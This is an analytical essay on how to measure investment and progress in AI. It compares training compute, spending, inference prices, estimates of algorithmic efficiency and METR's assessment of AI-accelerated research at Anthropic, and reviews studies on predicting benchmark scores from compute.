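A shortage of computing capacity makes this kind of distortion likely. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. A company that needs capacity immediately has to pay the market price. Spending can also grow more slowly than computing. Anthropic expects its own dedicated infrastructure to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity, so its spending could level off while its computing keeps growing.

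Different contract terms also distort comparisons between companies in the same year. A developer with a five-year contract and one that rents by the month could do identical research and report very different costs.

### Money goes out before the model arrives

Companies commit money long before they know what it will achieve. Anthropic's amended filing shows $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their current profits. These plans reflect what developers expect from AI, so using them as evidence that AI will improve is partly circular.

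Even after a company has spent money on a model, it takes time to release the model. Denain and Wu assume a delay of one quarter between spending and release. When spending grows fourfold a year, it grows about 1.4-fold in a quarter, so an error of one quarter in the assumed delay throws off the estimated investment behind a model by about 40 percent. An error of a full year throws it off by a factor of four.

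If spending grows steadily, assuming the wrong delay between spending and a model's release shifts the line on a chart of capability against spending but doesn't change its slope. Uneven spending is harder to match to models. Anthropic's third-quarter bill jumped, and an analyst who matched it to models released in that quarter would conclude that a dollar had suddenly become less productive. But the models the money helped create may not appear until 2027, and some of it paid for experiments that will influence several generations of models.

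### The price of using a capability

The price of using an existing capability is separate from the cost of creating models, and it has fallen very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

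The cost per question is more informative than the cost per token. If the price of a token falls by half but a model writes ten times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs five times as much. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

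That is much faster than 13-fold a year, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. They fall by 66 percent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32 percent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down.

The rate also varies with the type of task, at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Estimates from earlier studies vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 3.23-fold a year on one set of competition mathematics problems, 24.5-fold on another, and 10- to 1,000-fold across different levels of performance. The 13-fold figure is a useful average over one set of tests and is close to the tenfold fall that Altman described. In the full report, *The plunging price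 of thought*, Roodman dates the measured trend from 2023. The claim that it goes back to 2021 relies on coarser evidence.

Prices can also fall because investors are covering a company's losses, as Nils Lehr, a reader, pointed out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's post. But a subsidy that covers a constant share of costs doesn't change how fast prices fall. If OpenAI had always charged half of what an answer cost it, the price and the cost would have fallen equally fast. A subsidy can explain the fall only if that share keeps growing, and it would have to be enormous to explain most of a 725-fold fall. Anthropic's accounts are some evidence against subsidies on that scale. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating profit was 15 percent of revenue, counting research costs but not stock-based pay or the donation charges.

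Another reader objected that useful work involves more than a model's answer, because somebody may have to retry failed attempts, check the result and approve it. If a task requires $5 of AI and $5 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total cost from $10 to $5.38, which is less than half. Benchmark prices therefore probably overstate how quickly finished work is getting cheaper wherever people still check it.

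### How AI gets dearer and cheaper at once

People can correctly say that AI is getting more expensive or that it is getting cheaper, depending on what they measure. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion one year to create the best model available, and customers buy a billion answers from it at $1 each. The next year, the developer spends $3.5 billion on a better model. Its answers also cost $1, but answers as good as the old model's now cost 8 cents. Customers buy 3 billion of the $1 answers and 5 billion of the 8-cent answers.

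| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creating the best model | $1 billion | $3.5 billion | 3.5 times as much |
| Price of the best answer available | $1.00 | $1.00 | None |
| Price of an answer of year 1 quality | $1.00 | $0.08 | 13-fold fall |
| Customers' total bill | $1 billion | $3.4 billion | 3.4 times as much |

Total spending rises because customers buy more answers and many switch to the better model. Axios calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more overall. Anthropic's results show the same pattern on a small scale. Price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but usage grew enough that revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

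A chart of spending against the best score also leaves out the price reductions that some of the spending produced. OpenAI had to develop GPT-5.6 Luna before anyone could get a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004. Other models had already passed 75 percent, so this work did not raise the best score, but it made the capability far cheaper to use.

Adjusting spending for this fall in the price of an answer, as economists adjust wages for inflation, would distort comparisons of investment across years. It would treat a dollar spent on training in 2026 as worth 13 dollars from 2025. The price of an answer falls partly because developers have spent money on better models, so the adjustment would count the results of investment as part of the investment. Adjusting for the price of computing instead avoids most of this problem.

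## Separating larger inputs from better methods

Even exact counts of operations, tokens and dollars don't measure improvements in how efficiently developers use them. If a developer needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain score last year and needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year, its methods have become four times as efficient. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. The term covers any change in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute, so it includes better text filtering even without a new algorithm.

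### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a chosen reference date, so it combines larger inputs and better methods in one number. A model trained with twice the compute of its predecessor, using methods that need half as much compute for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, defines the increase more strictly, as the factor by which a developer would have had to scale up the earlier model's compute to match the later model. The developer is assumed to use only methods from the earlier date and to have about three months to adapt them to the larger run.

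Developers almost never run this experiment. By the time a company can afford a run ten times as large, it has better methods and no reason to use the old ones. Researchers therefore estimate the gain indirectly, in one of two ways.

One method is to fix a level of capability and track, as new models come out, the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early example in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. This method measures catching up, since it shows how little compute developers need to reproduce an existing capability.

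The other approach is to estimate how much compute alone raises capability, subtract that from the total gain, and attribute the remainder to better methods. This works for the most capable models, which have no stronger model to match. But the remainder also includes the effects of anything else the analyst didn't measure, such as longer reasoning or training aimed at particular benchmarks.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

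For several years the standard estimate was that efficiency improved about threefold a year. It comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, considering only pretraining. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or grew 2.83-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues note that this amounts to about 22,000-fold over the whole period. Newer models also tended to use more compute, so the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate statistically. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might reduce the total gain by a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold.

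A second estimate comes from the 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Ho and colleagues relate each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from compute alone, and b is the quality of the methods. Finding k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. The estimate uses three of Meta's model families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because Meta trained the models within each family with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

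With k fixed, the equation gives a value of b for every model whose compute is known. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. This estimate excludes distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Achieving the same yearly gain with compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

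A fivefold yearly increase in compute would add 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods would add 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 units a year by which frontier capability actually rose. A simple plot of capability against compute shows a gain of about 0.8 units for each tenfold increase in compute, so roughly half of that gain is due to better methods.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20, which implies that efficiency grew fourfold a year. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold growth, because a lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the plausible range runs from no gain to 50-fold a year. When they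 tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025. It draws a line for each of a dozen score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Each line runs through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median fall in the compute needed was 16-fold a year. The weighted average was 57-fold, with weights that the analyst chose by judgement.

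| What the estimate covers | Models from | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| The most capable models | Up to 2025 | About 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| The models with the best methods | Up to 2025 | About 9-fold (range 3 to 40) |
| Catching up with an existing capability | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can distil the leading model or use it to write training data. The follower also knows that the capability is achievable, and may know roughly how the leader did it. The catch-up rate is the one needed to estimate how soon a smaller company could reproduce today's best model, but it would exaggerate how much the best model itself will improve through better methods.

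### Do a few wasteful models explain the highest estimate?

In an online discussion of the catch-up estimate, a critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Each was the first model in the data to reach certain scores, and many people believe that their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully, later models that reach the same score will look like enormous advances.

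The analyst responded by repeating the calculation without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. At three score levels that included neither model, the falls were 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic conceded that the claim about the two models was wrong.

A more serious objection is that the rates for individual score levels vary widely, from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold figure comes from six models released within seven months, and leaving out that level would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median of 16-fold would hardly change, so it is the more robust of the two headline numbers.

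Even 16-fold may be too high. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on benchmark questions or for that kind of test. Many are also reasoning models, which need less training compute to reach a given score but more inference compute for every answer. The data also leave out closed models whose compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute. If so, the fall in compute from Grok 3 to later models was less steep than it appears.

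The two sides ended up much closer than the title of the analysis suggests. Taking other evidence into account, the analyst expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2- to 200-fold. The critic predicted a 13-fold fall for one score and agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

### How much of the growth comes from compute

The choice among these estimates decides whether larger inputs or better methods look like the main source of progress. Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year. If efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. Splitting a product into shares requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

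compute's share = ln 4 ÷ (ln 4 + ln(gain in efficiency))

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Share from compute | Share from methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 56% | 44% |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 44% | 56% |
| 16-fold | 64-fold | 33% | 67% |

Compute is the larger contributor in the older estimate but the smaller one in both newer estimates. The last row probably understates compute's share for frontier models, since it uses a catch-up rate. The middle row is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues consider anything from no gain to a 50-fold gain from better methods plausible, and compute's share falls from 100 percent to 26 percent across that range.

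### Methods that work only in large runs

The calculation also assumes that a better method multiplies efficiency by the same factor in every training run. Ho and colleagues make this assumption because they lack the data to test it, and Gundlach and colleagues present evidence that it is wrong for the most important methods.

Their experiments began with a small transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all current language models use. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over the LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Even after adding published estimates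 for methods they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, whereas the improvements to transformers since 2017 helped about equally at every size tested.

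Extending these curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives a very different total:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Training on more tokens, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total gain in logarithmic terms. A 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000-fold estimate remains, which better data or less well-known methods might explain. However, the results are extrapolated very far from the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, and the total is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

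A developer with a small budget would have seen far less progress over the same decade. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

When a method's benefit depends on scale, there is no single correct way to divide progress between compute and methods. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a mixture-of-experts model is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer that switches from the ordinary design to mixture-of-experts while moving from the lower budget to the higher one increases its effective compute 400,000-fold. An analyst who counts the design change first, at the lower budget, will credit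 it with a factor of 1.1, or less than 1 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who counts the increase in compute first will credit the design change with a factor of four, or 11 percent.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and never changes its methods. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because the advantage of transformers widens as the runs get larger. Relative to ordinary transformers, its efficiency stays constant at twofold. An analyst who used LSTMs as the reference would therefore report rapid algorithmic progress when the developer had only spent more on compute.

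Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts the argument but doubts that it matters much for the figures AI companies use internally. He asks whether AI systems that improve their own methods could make very fast progress without more chips. Estimates of efficiency gains from a period of growing compute would overstate the chance of this, because part of the gain came from larger runs.

The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the two models. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it would also train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the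 gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold, and the reported figure was slightly too high.

Davidson's mixture-of-experts numbers support the same conclusion. If the benefit grows smoothly from 1.1-fold to fourfold between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOP, tripling the compute raises the benefit by only about 13 percent, while a thousandfold increase more than doubles it. Scale-dependence is therefore a large problem for comparisons going back to 2012 but probably a modest one for comparisons between successive models. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the results of the smaller training runs that would settle the question.

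### The case that methods have dominated

Kaplan has access to figures for Anthropic's models that outsiders must estimate. In December 2026 he judged that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. If "dominated" means that methods supplied more than half of the logarithmic growth, and compute grew fourfold a year, then efficiency must have grown more than fourfold a year, which fits the sixfold estimate but not the threefold one.

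Public figures for Claude support the same conclusion. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released score on the AECI rose by 39 points, from 140.5 to 179.4. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but suppose that Fable 5.2 used 10²⁷, about thirty times the estimate for 3.7 Sonnet. At the average slope for the Llama families, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 points on the ECI. If AECI points are about the same size, thirty times the compute would explain about 14 of the 39 points. The steepest of the three Llama slopes would raise that to 16, still less than half.

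This calculation relies on slopes from models whose developer spent nearly all the compute on pretraining. If compute for reinforcement learning raises scores faster, as it did in the first reasoning models, compute explains more of the 39 points. But Fable 5.2 may also have used much less than 10²⁷ FLOP, in which case methods would explain more of the gain.

Compute still matters even if methods supply most of the growth because, as Kaplan points out, the experiments that lead to better methods also use compute. The 56 percent of growth attributed to methods did not come from making the final run larger, but much of it still came from the compute the company used for experiments.

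Methods that depend on scale make large experiments even more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method may help little in a small test, or even hurt performance, so a developer that can run only small tests might reject it. A company with more compute could therefore find better methods and gain more from each one.

### AI systems that do research

Research labour is the other main input to finding better methods, and AI systems now do some of it. None of the three measures captures this contribution directly. The compute of a final run and the number of training tokens both exclude it. A company's computing bill includes the cost of running AI research agents but doesn't show how much they speed up the research.

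METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to measure that effect. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic had invited METR as it prepared to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

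The main public evidence is the AECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

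Any short series of capability scores can also show a false acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting a doubling in the rate of progress, using simulated data with no acceleration, it gave a false positive 38 percent of the time on average. METR used a different analysis and had other evidence, so that error rate does not apply to its work, but it is a reason not to rely on the score trend alone.

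*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

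Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check the score trend but not the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

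Anthropic's speed-up may have come from large-scale reasoning training rather than from AI assistance with research. nostalgebraist raised this possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, after METR published its assessment. The comment suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from this training that OpenAI had got in 2024, only later. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, nostalgebraist pointed out, because the agents of the time were not good enough.

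METR's finding about compute does not rule out reasoning training as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. METR itself thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress has stayed fast since then, and the evidence that might resolve it is redacted. If reasoning training is the explanation, Anthropic's faster progress still came from better methods, but people may have developed them without much help from AI.

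Anthropic's safety policy uses this distinction in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". To meet the threshold, capabilities must advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's published conclusions that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

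Cotra also explains why AI would have to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years' growth into one, a 576-fold increase (24 × 24). If compute still grows only fourfold, efficiency has to grow 144-fold, so methods must improve about 2.8 times as fast as before. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, but Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

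Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and models research output as the square root of their product. If experiment compute stays the same, tripling output takes nine times the labour, so the 2- to 3-fold range becomes 4- to 9-fold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

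The agreement with the staff's figure is suggestive, but the estimate depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour accounted for two-thirds of research output and experiments for one-third, improving methods 2.8 times as fast would take about 4.6 times the labour, compared with 7.7 times under Cotra's formula.

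## Testing which input predicts capability best

Predictions of a new model's score are easier to check than estimates of algorithmic progress, which depend on assumptions such as how much a tenfold increase in compute would have raised scores with no change in methods. If compute measures investment better than data or spending does, compute alone should predict a new model's score more accurately than token count alone or cost alone.

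### How to run the comparison

An analyst first fixes the capability scale and the list of models, so that every input has to predict the same scores. The baseline is the release date alone, which is public and predicts capability fairly well when progress is steady. An input that predicts no better than the date adds little to a forecast. The analyst fits one curve per input to the earlier or smaller models, uses each curve to predict the later or larger ones, and compares the errors. The analyst tests the curves on models left out of the fit because a flexible curve can match known scores closely and still miss new ones.

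Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested compute and release date as predictors of capability, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, used the first group to predict the second, then the first two to predict the third, and so on. To adjust for overtraining, they replaced each compute figure with the smallest amount of compute that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 10.2 percentage points for compute and 14.6 for release date.

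Among the best models, the winner depended on the method. Compute did slightly better when the researchers predicted benchmark scores directly. The date did better when they first predicted a general rating and then converted it into a score:

| Method | Error using compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the score directly | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Predict a rating based on users' votes first | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
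| Predict a summary of benchmark results first | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date may predict capability well here because it reflects both growing compute and improving methods, as Pimpale and colleagues suggest. But they had few leading models to test, and they picked them separately for each input. A model can be the best so far on its release date without being the best for its compute, so the two columns may cover different models.

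### When every input rises together

A more basic problem is that each input has grown steadily enough to stand in for the date. In this invented example, the best model improves by 10 points a year:

| Model | Year | Compute | Tokens | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 trillion | $0.4 million | 100 |
| B | 2 | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.2 trillion | $1.4 million | 110 |
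| C | 3 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 trillion | $4.9 million | 120 |
| D | 4 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 trillion | $17 million | 130 |
| E | 5 | 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 trillion | $60 million | Unknown |
| F | 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 trillion | $12 million | Unknown |

With the inputs on a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits models A to D almost perfectly whether it uses the date, compute, tokens or cost. All four lines predict a score of 140 for model E, which continues every trend, so E can't be used to choose between them. The predictions differ for model F, which used as much compute as D and as many tokens as C, and whose developer paid less per operation than D's did. The date predicts a score of 140 for F, compute 130, cost 127 and tokens 120.

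Putting several inputs into one equation doesn't help either. A formula that adds 5 points a year and 5 points for every fivefold increase in compute also fits A to D, as does any other split of the 10 points between time and compute. Ho and colleagues had this problem when they fitted capability to compute and release date together to check their estimate that efficiency grows sixfold a year. The combined equation gave 20-fold growth a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 40. They cautioned that growth in compute and improvements in methods probably tracked each other too closely for the equation to show which had contributed more.

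Models like F can help show which input predicts capability best, and there are several ways to find them. In controlled training runs, researchers vary compute while keeping the methods fixed. Models released in the same year can have very different budgets. Developers also sometimes change their approach. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. These changes are most informative when they involve only one input or method. Epoch AI points out that developers increased inference compute, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months of 2024, so the jump in scores can't be used to tell which mattered most.

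### Three predictors on the same models

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared three predictors on tasks where a model has to write out a solution: training compute; the numbers of parameters and training tokens, entered separately; and the likelihood of reference solutions, meaning the probability that a model gives to the worked answers supplied with the benchmark.

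The researchers used Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published copies saved at many points in training, which together span about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in compute. The models attempted 128 school-level problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH, many times each. The score was the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For compute, the researchers fitted this formula:

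−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α

C is compute, and E sets a maximum pass rate, however much compute is used. The second formula has separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the Chinchilla formula, and the third replaces compute with the likelihood of the reference solutions.

Each formula had to predict the most expensive model, which has 12 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens and took 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. The researchers fitted the formulas using only cheaper copies, then repeated the test with lower and lower limits on compute. This showed how far below the target they could go before the fitted constants became unstable:

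| Predictor | Error on the largest model | Stable range, GSM8K | Stable range, MATH exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Similar to the others, slightly higher for few attempts | 1.5–2.5 orders of magnitude | 3 orders |
| Parameters and tokens | Similar to the others | 1.5–2.5 orders | 3 orders for parameters, 1 for tokens |
| Likelihood of reference solutions | Similar to the others, slightly higher for many attempts | About 5 orders | 2 orders |

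On GSM8K, compute reliably predicted the pass rate for one or 100 attempts once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error in the logarithm of the pass rate then levelled off at about 10 percent. At that error, the prediction for a true pass rate of 5 percent would fall between 3.7 and 6.7 percent.

The likelihood of reference solutions had by far the most stable constants on GSM8K, but its predictions were no more accurate, and its advantage in stability disappeared on MATH. Schaeffer and colleagues don't know why the two benchmarks differ. The likelihood also isn't an investment, and nobody can measure it until at least part of training is complete. A developer planning a run would first have to predict it from something else, such as compute.

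A formula that separates parameters from tokens fitted the whole set of models more closely than one based on compute, but was no better at predicting the largest model. The researchers proved that it reduces to the compute formula if developers always divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way. Separating the two should therefore help most when some models are heavily overtrained and others are not. The study covers one family of models trained on one text collection, so it can't show how well any of the predictions would work across developers.

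### Predicting accuracy from the training budget

Researchers at Apple tested compute on newer models and a wider range of tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they used a formula with no fixed ceiling:

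−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first rescaled so that guessing scores zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve. For example, with an invented exponent of 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 5 percent, successive tenfold increases in compute raise accuracy to 15, 30, 47 and 62 percent.

They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. If compute grows fivefold a year, a 6.7-fold increase takes about 14 months, so a developer that keeps its methods fixed could realistically plan that far ahead.

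Many earlier researchers first predicted the likelihood of the correct answer from compute, then converted that likelihood into accuracy. Errors from the first stage of this method carry over into the second. In a comparison by Krajewski and colleagues, a formula that predicts accuracy directly from compute missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7.

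The success of the direct formula seems to conflict with *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which explains why compute often predicts multiple-choice results badly. Suppose extra compute raises the probability of the right answer from 10 to 20 percent and that of one wrong answer from 5 to 25 percent. The model now picks the wrong answer, even though the right one has become more likely. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of questions. For measures that compare the correct answer with the other choices, only about 40 percent of questions had such a high correlation. The direct formula can still predict a benchmark's average well because the irregularities of individual questions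 partly cancel out.

A compute curve also applies only to the kind of data the models were trained on. When the Apple team switched to C4, an older collection of web text, its models still improved predictably on eight general tests but scored at chance level on mathematics and code. Comparing the two studies also suggests that data matters. The compute formula for Pythia implies a ceiling of about 14 percent for single attempts at GSM8K. Apple's largest models used similar amounts of compute and scored around 58 percent, a figure inferred from the ratio of absolute to relative error. The testing methods differed, but Apple's data also included a large set of worked mathematics problems.

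### Why compute predicts better within a family

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) examined this problem across 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains in much the same way. The paper combined eight benchmarks into a few general capability scores, the first of which captured nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. Within each family, this score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

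But each model family had its own line. Ten times the compute raised Llama 2's score by 0.52 units, but raised the score of OPT, an older Meta family, by only 0.13. At 10²³ FLOP, the fitted scores were −0.15 for OPT, 0.12 for Llama 2 and 0.34 for Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Raising Llama 2's score by 0.49, the gap between OPT and Qwen1.5, would take about nine times the compute. Fitting a single line to all the families treats these differences in data and methods as random error.

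The researchers called their alternative "observational scaling laws" because it uses existing models' benchmark scores instead of new training runs. They fitted the laws to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on other tasks. When they used compute to make the predictions, the typical error was about 35 percentage points for two-digit multiplication and 14 for questions in Persian. With capability scores, the errors were about 10 and 6 points. The method works well for predicting one ability from others, but it can't replace a measure of investment, because a model must exist before anyone can test it.

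### Ranking models from the same period

Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of the influence of the release date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison statistically for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its compute, developer and release period (one of three). Compute accounted for 32 percent of the differences in scores, the developer for 14 percent and the period for about 7 percent. None of these factors explained the other 47 percent, which came from differences between individual models.

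Even after this adjustment, models from the same developer varied widely in efficiency. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. If these differences follow a bell curve, a model with three times the compute of another from the same developer and period will outscore it about 70 percent of the time, and one with ten times the compute will do so about 87 percent of the time. Compute is therefore a reasonable guide to rankings when models differ tenfold or more in compute, but a poor one when they are close.

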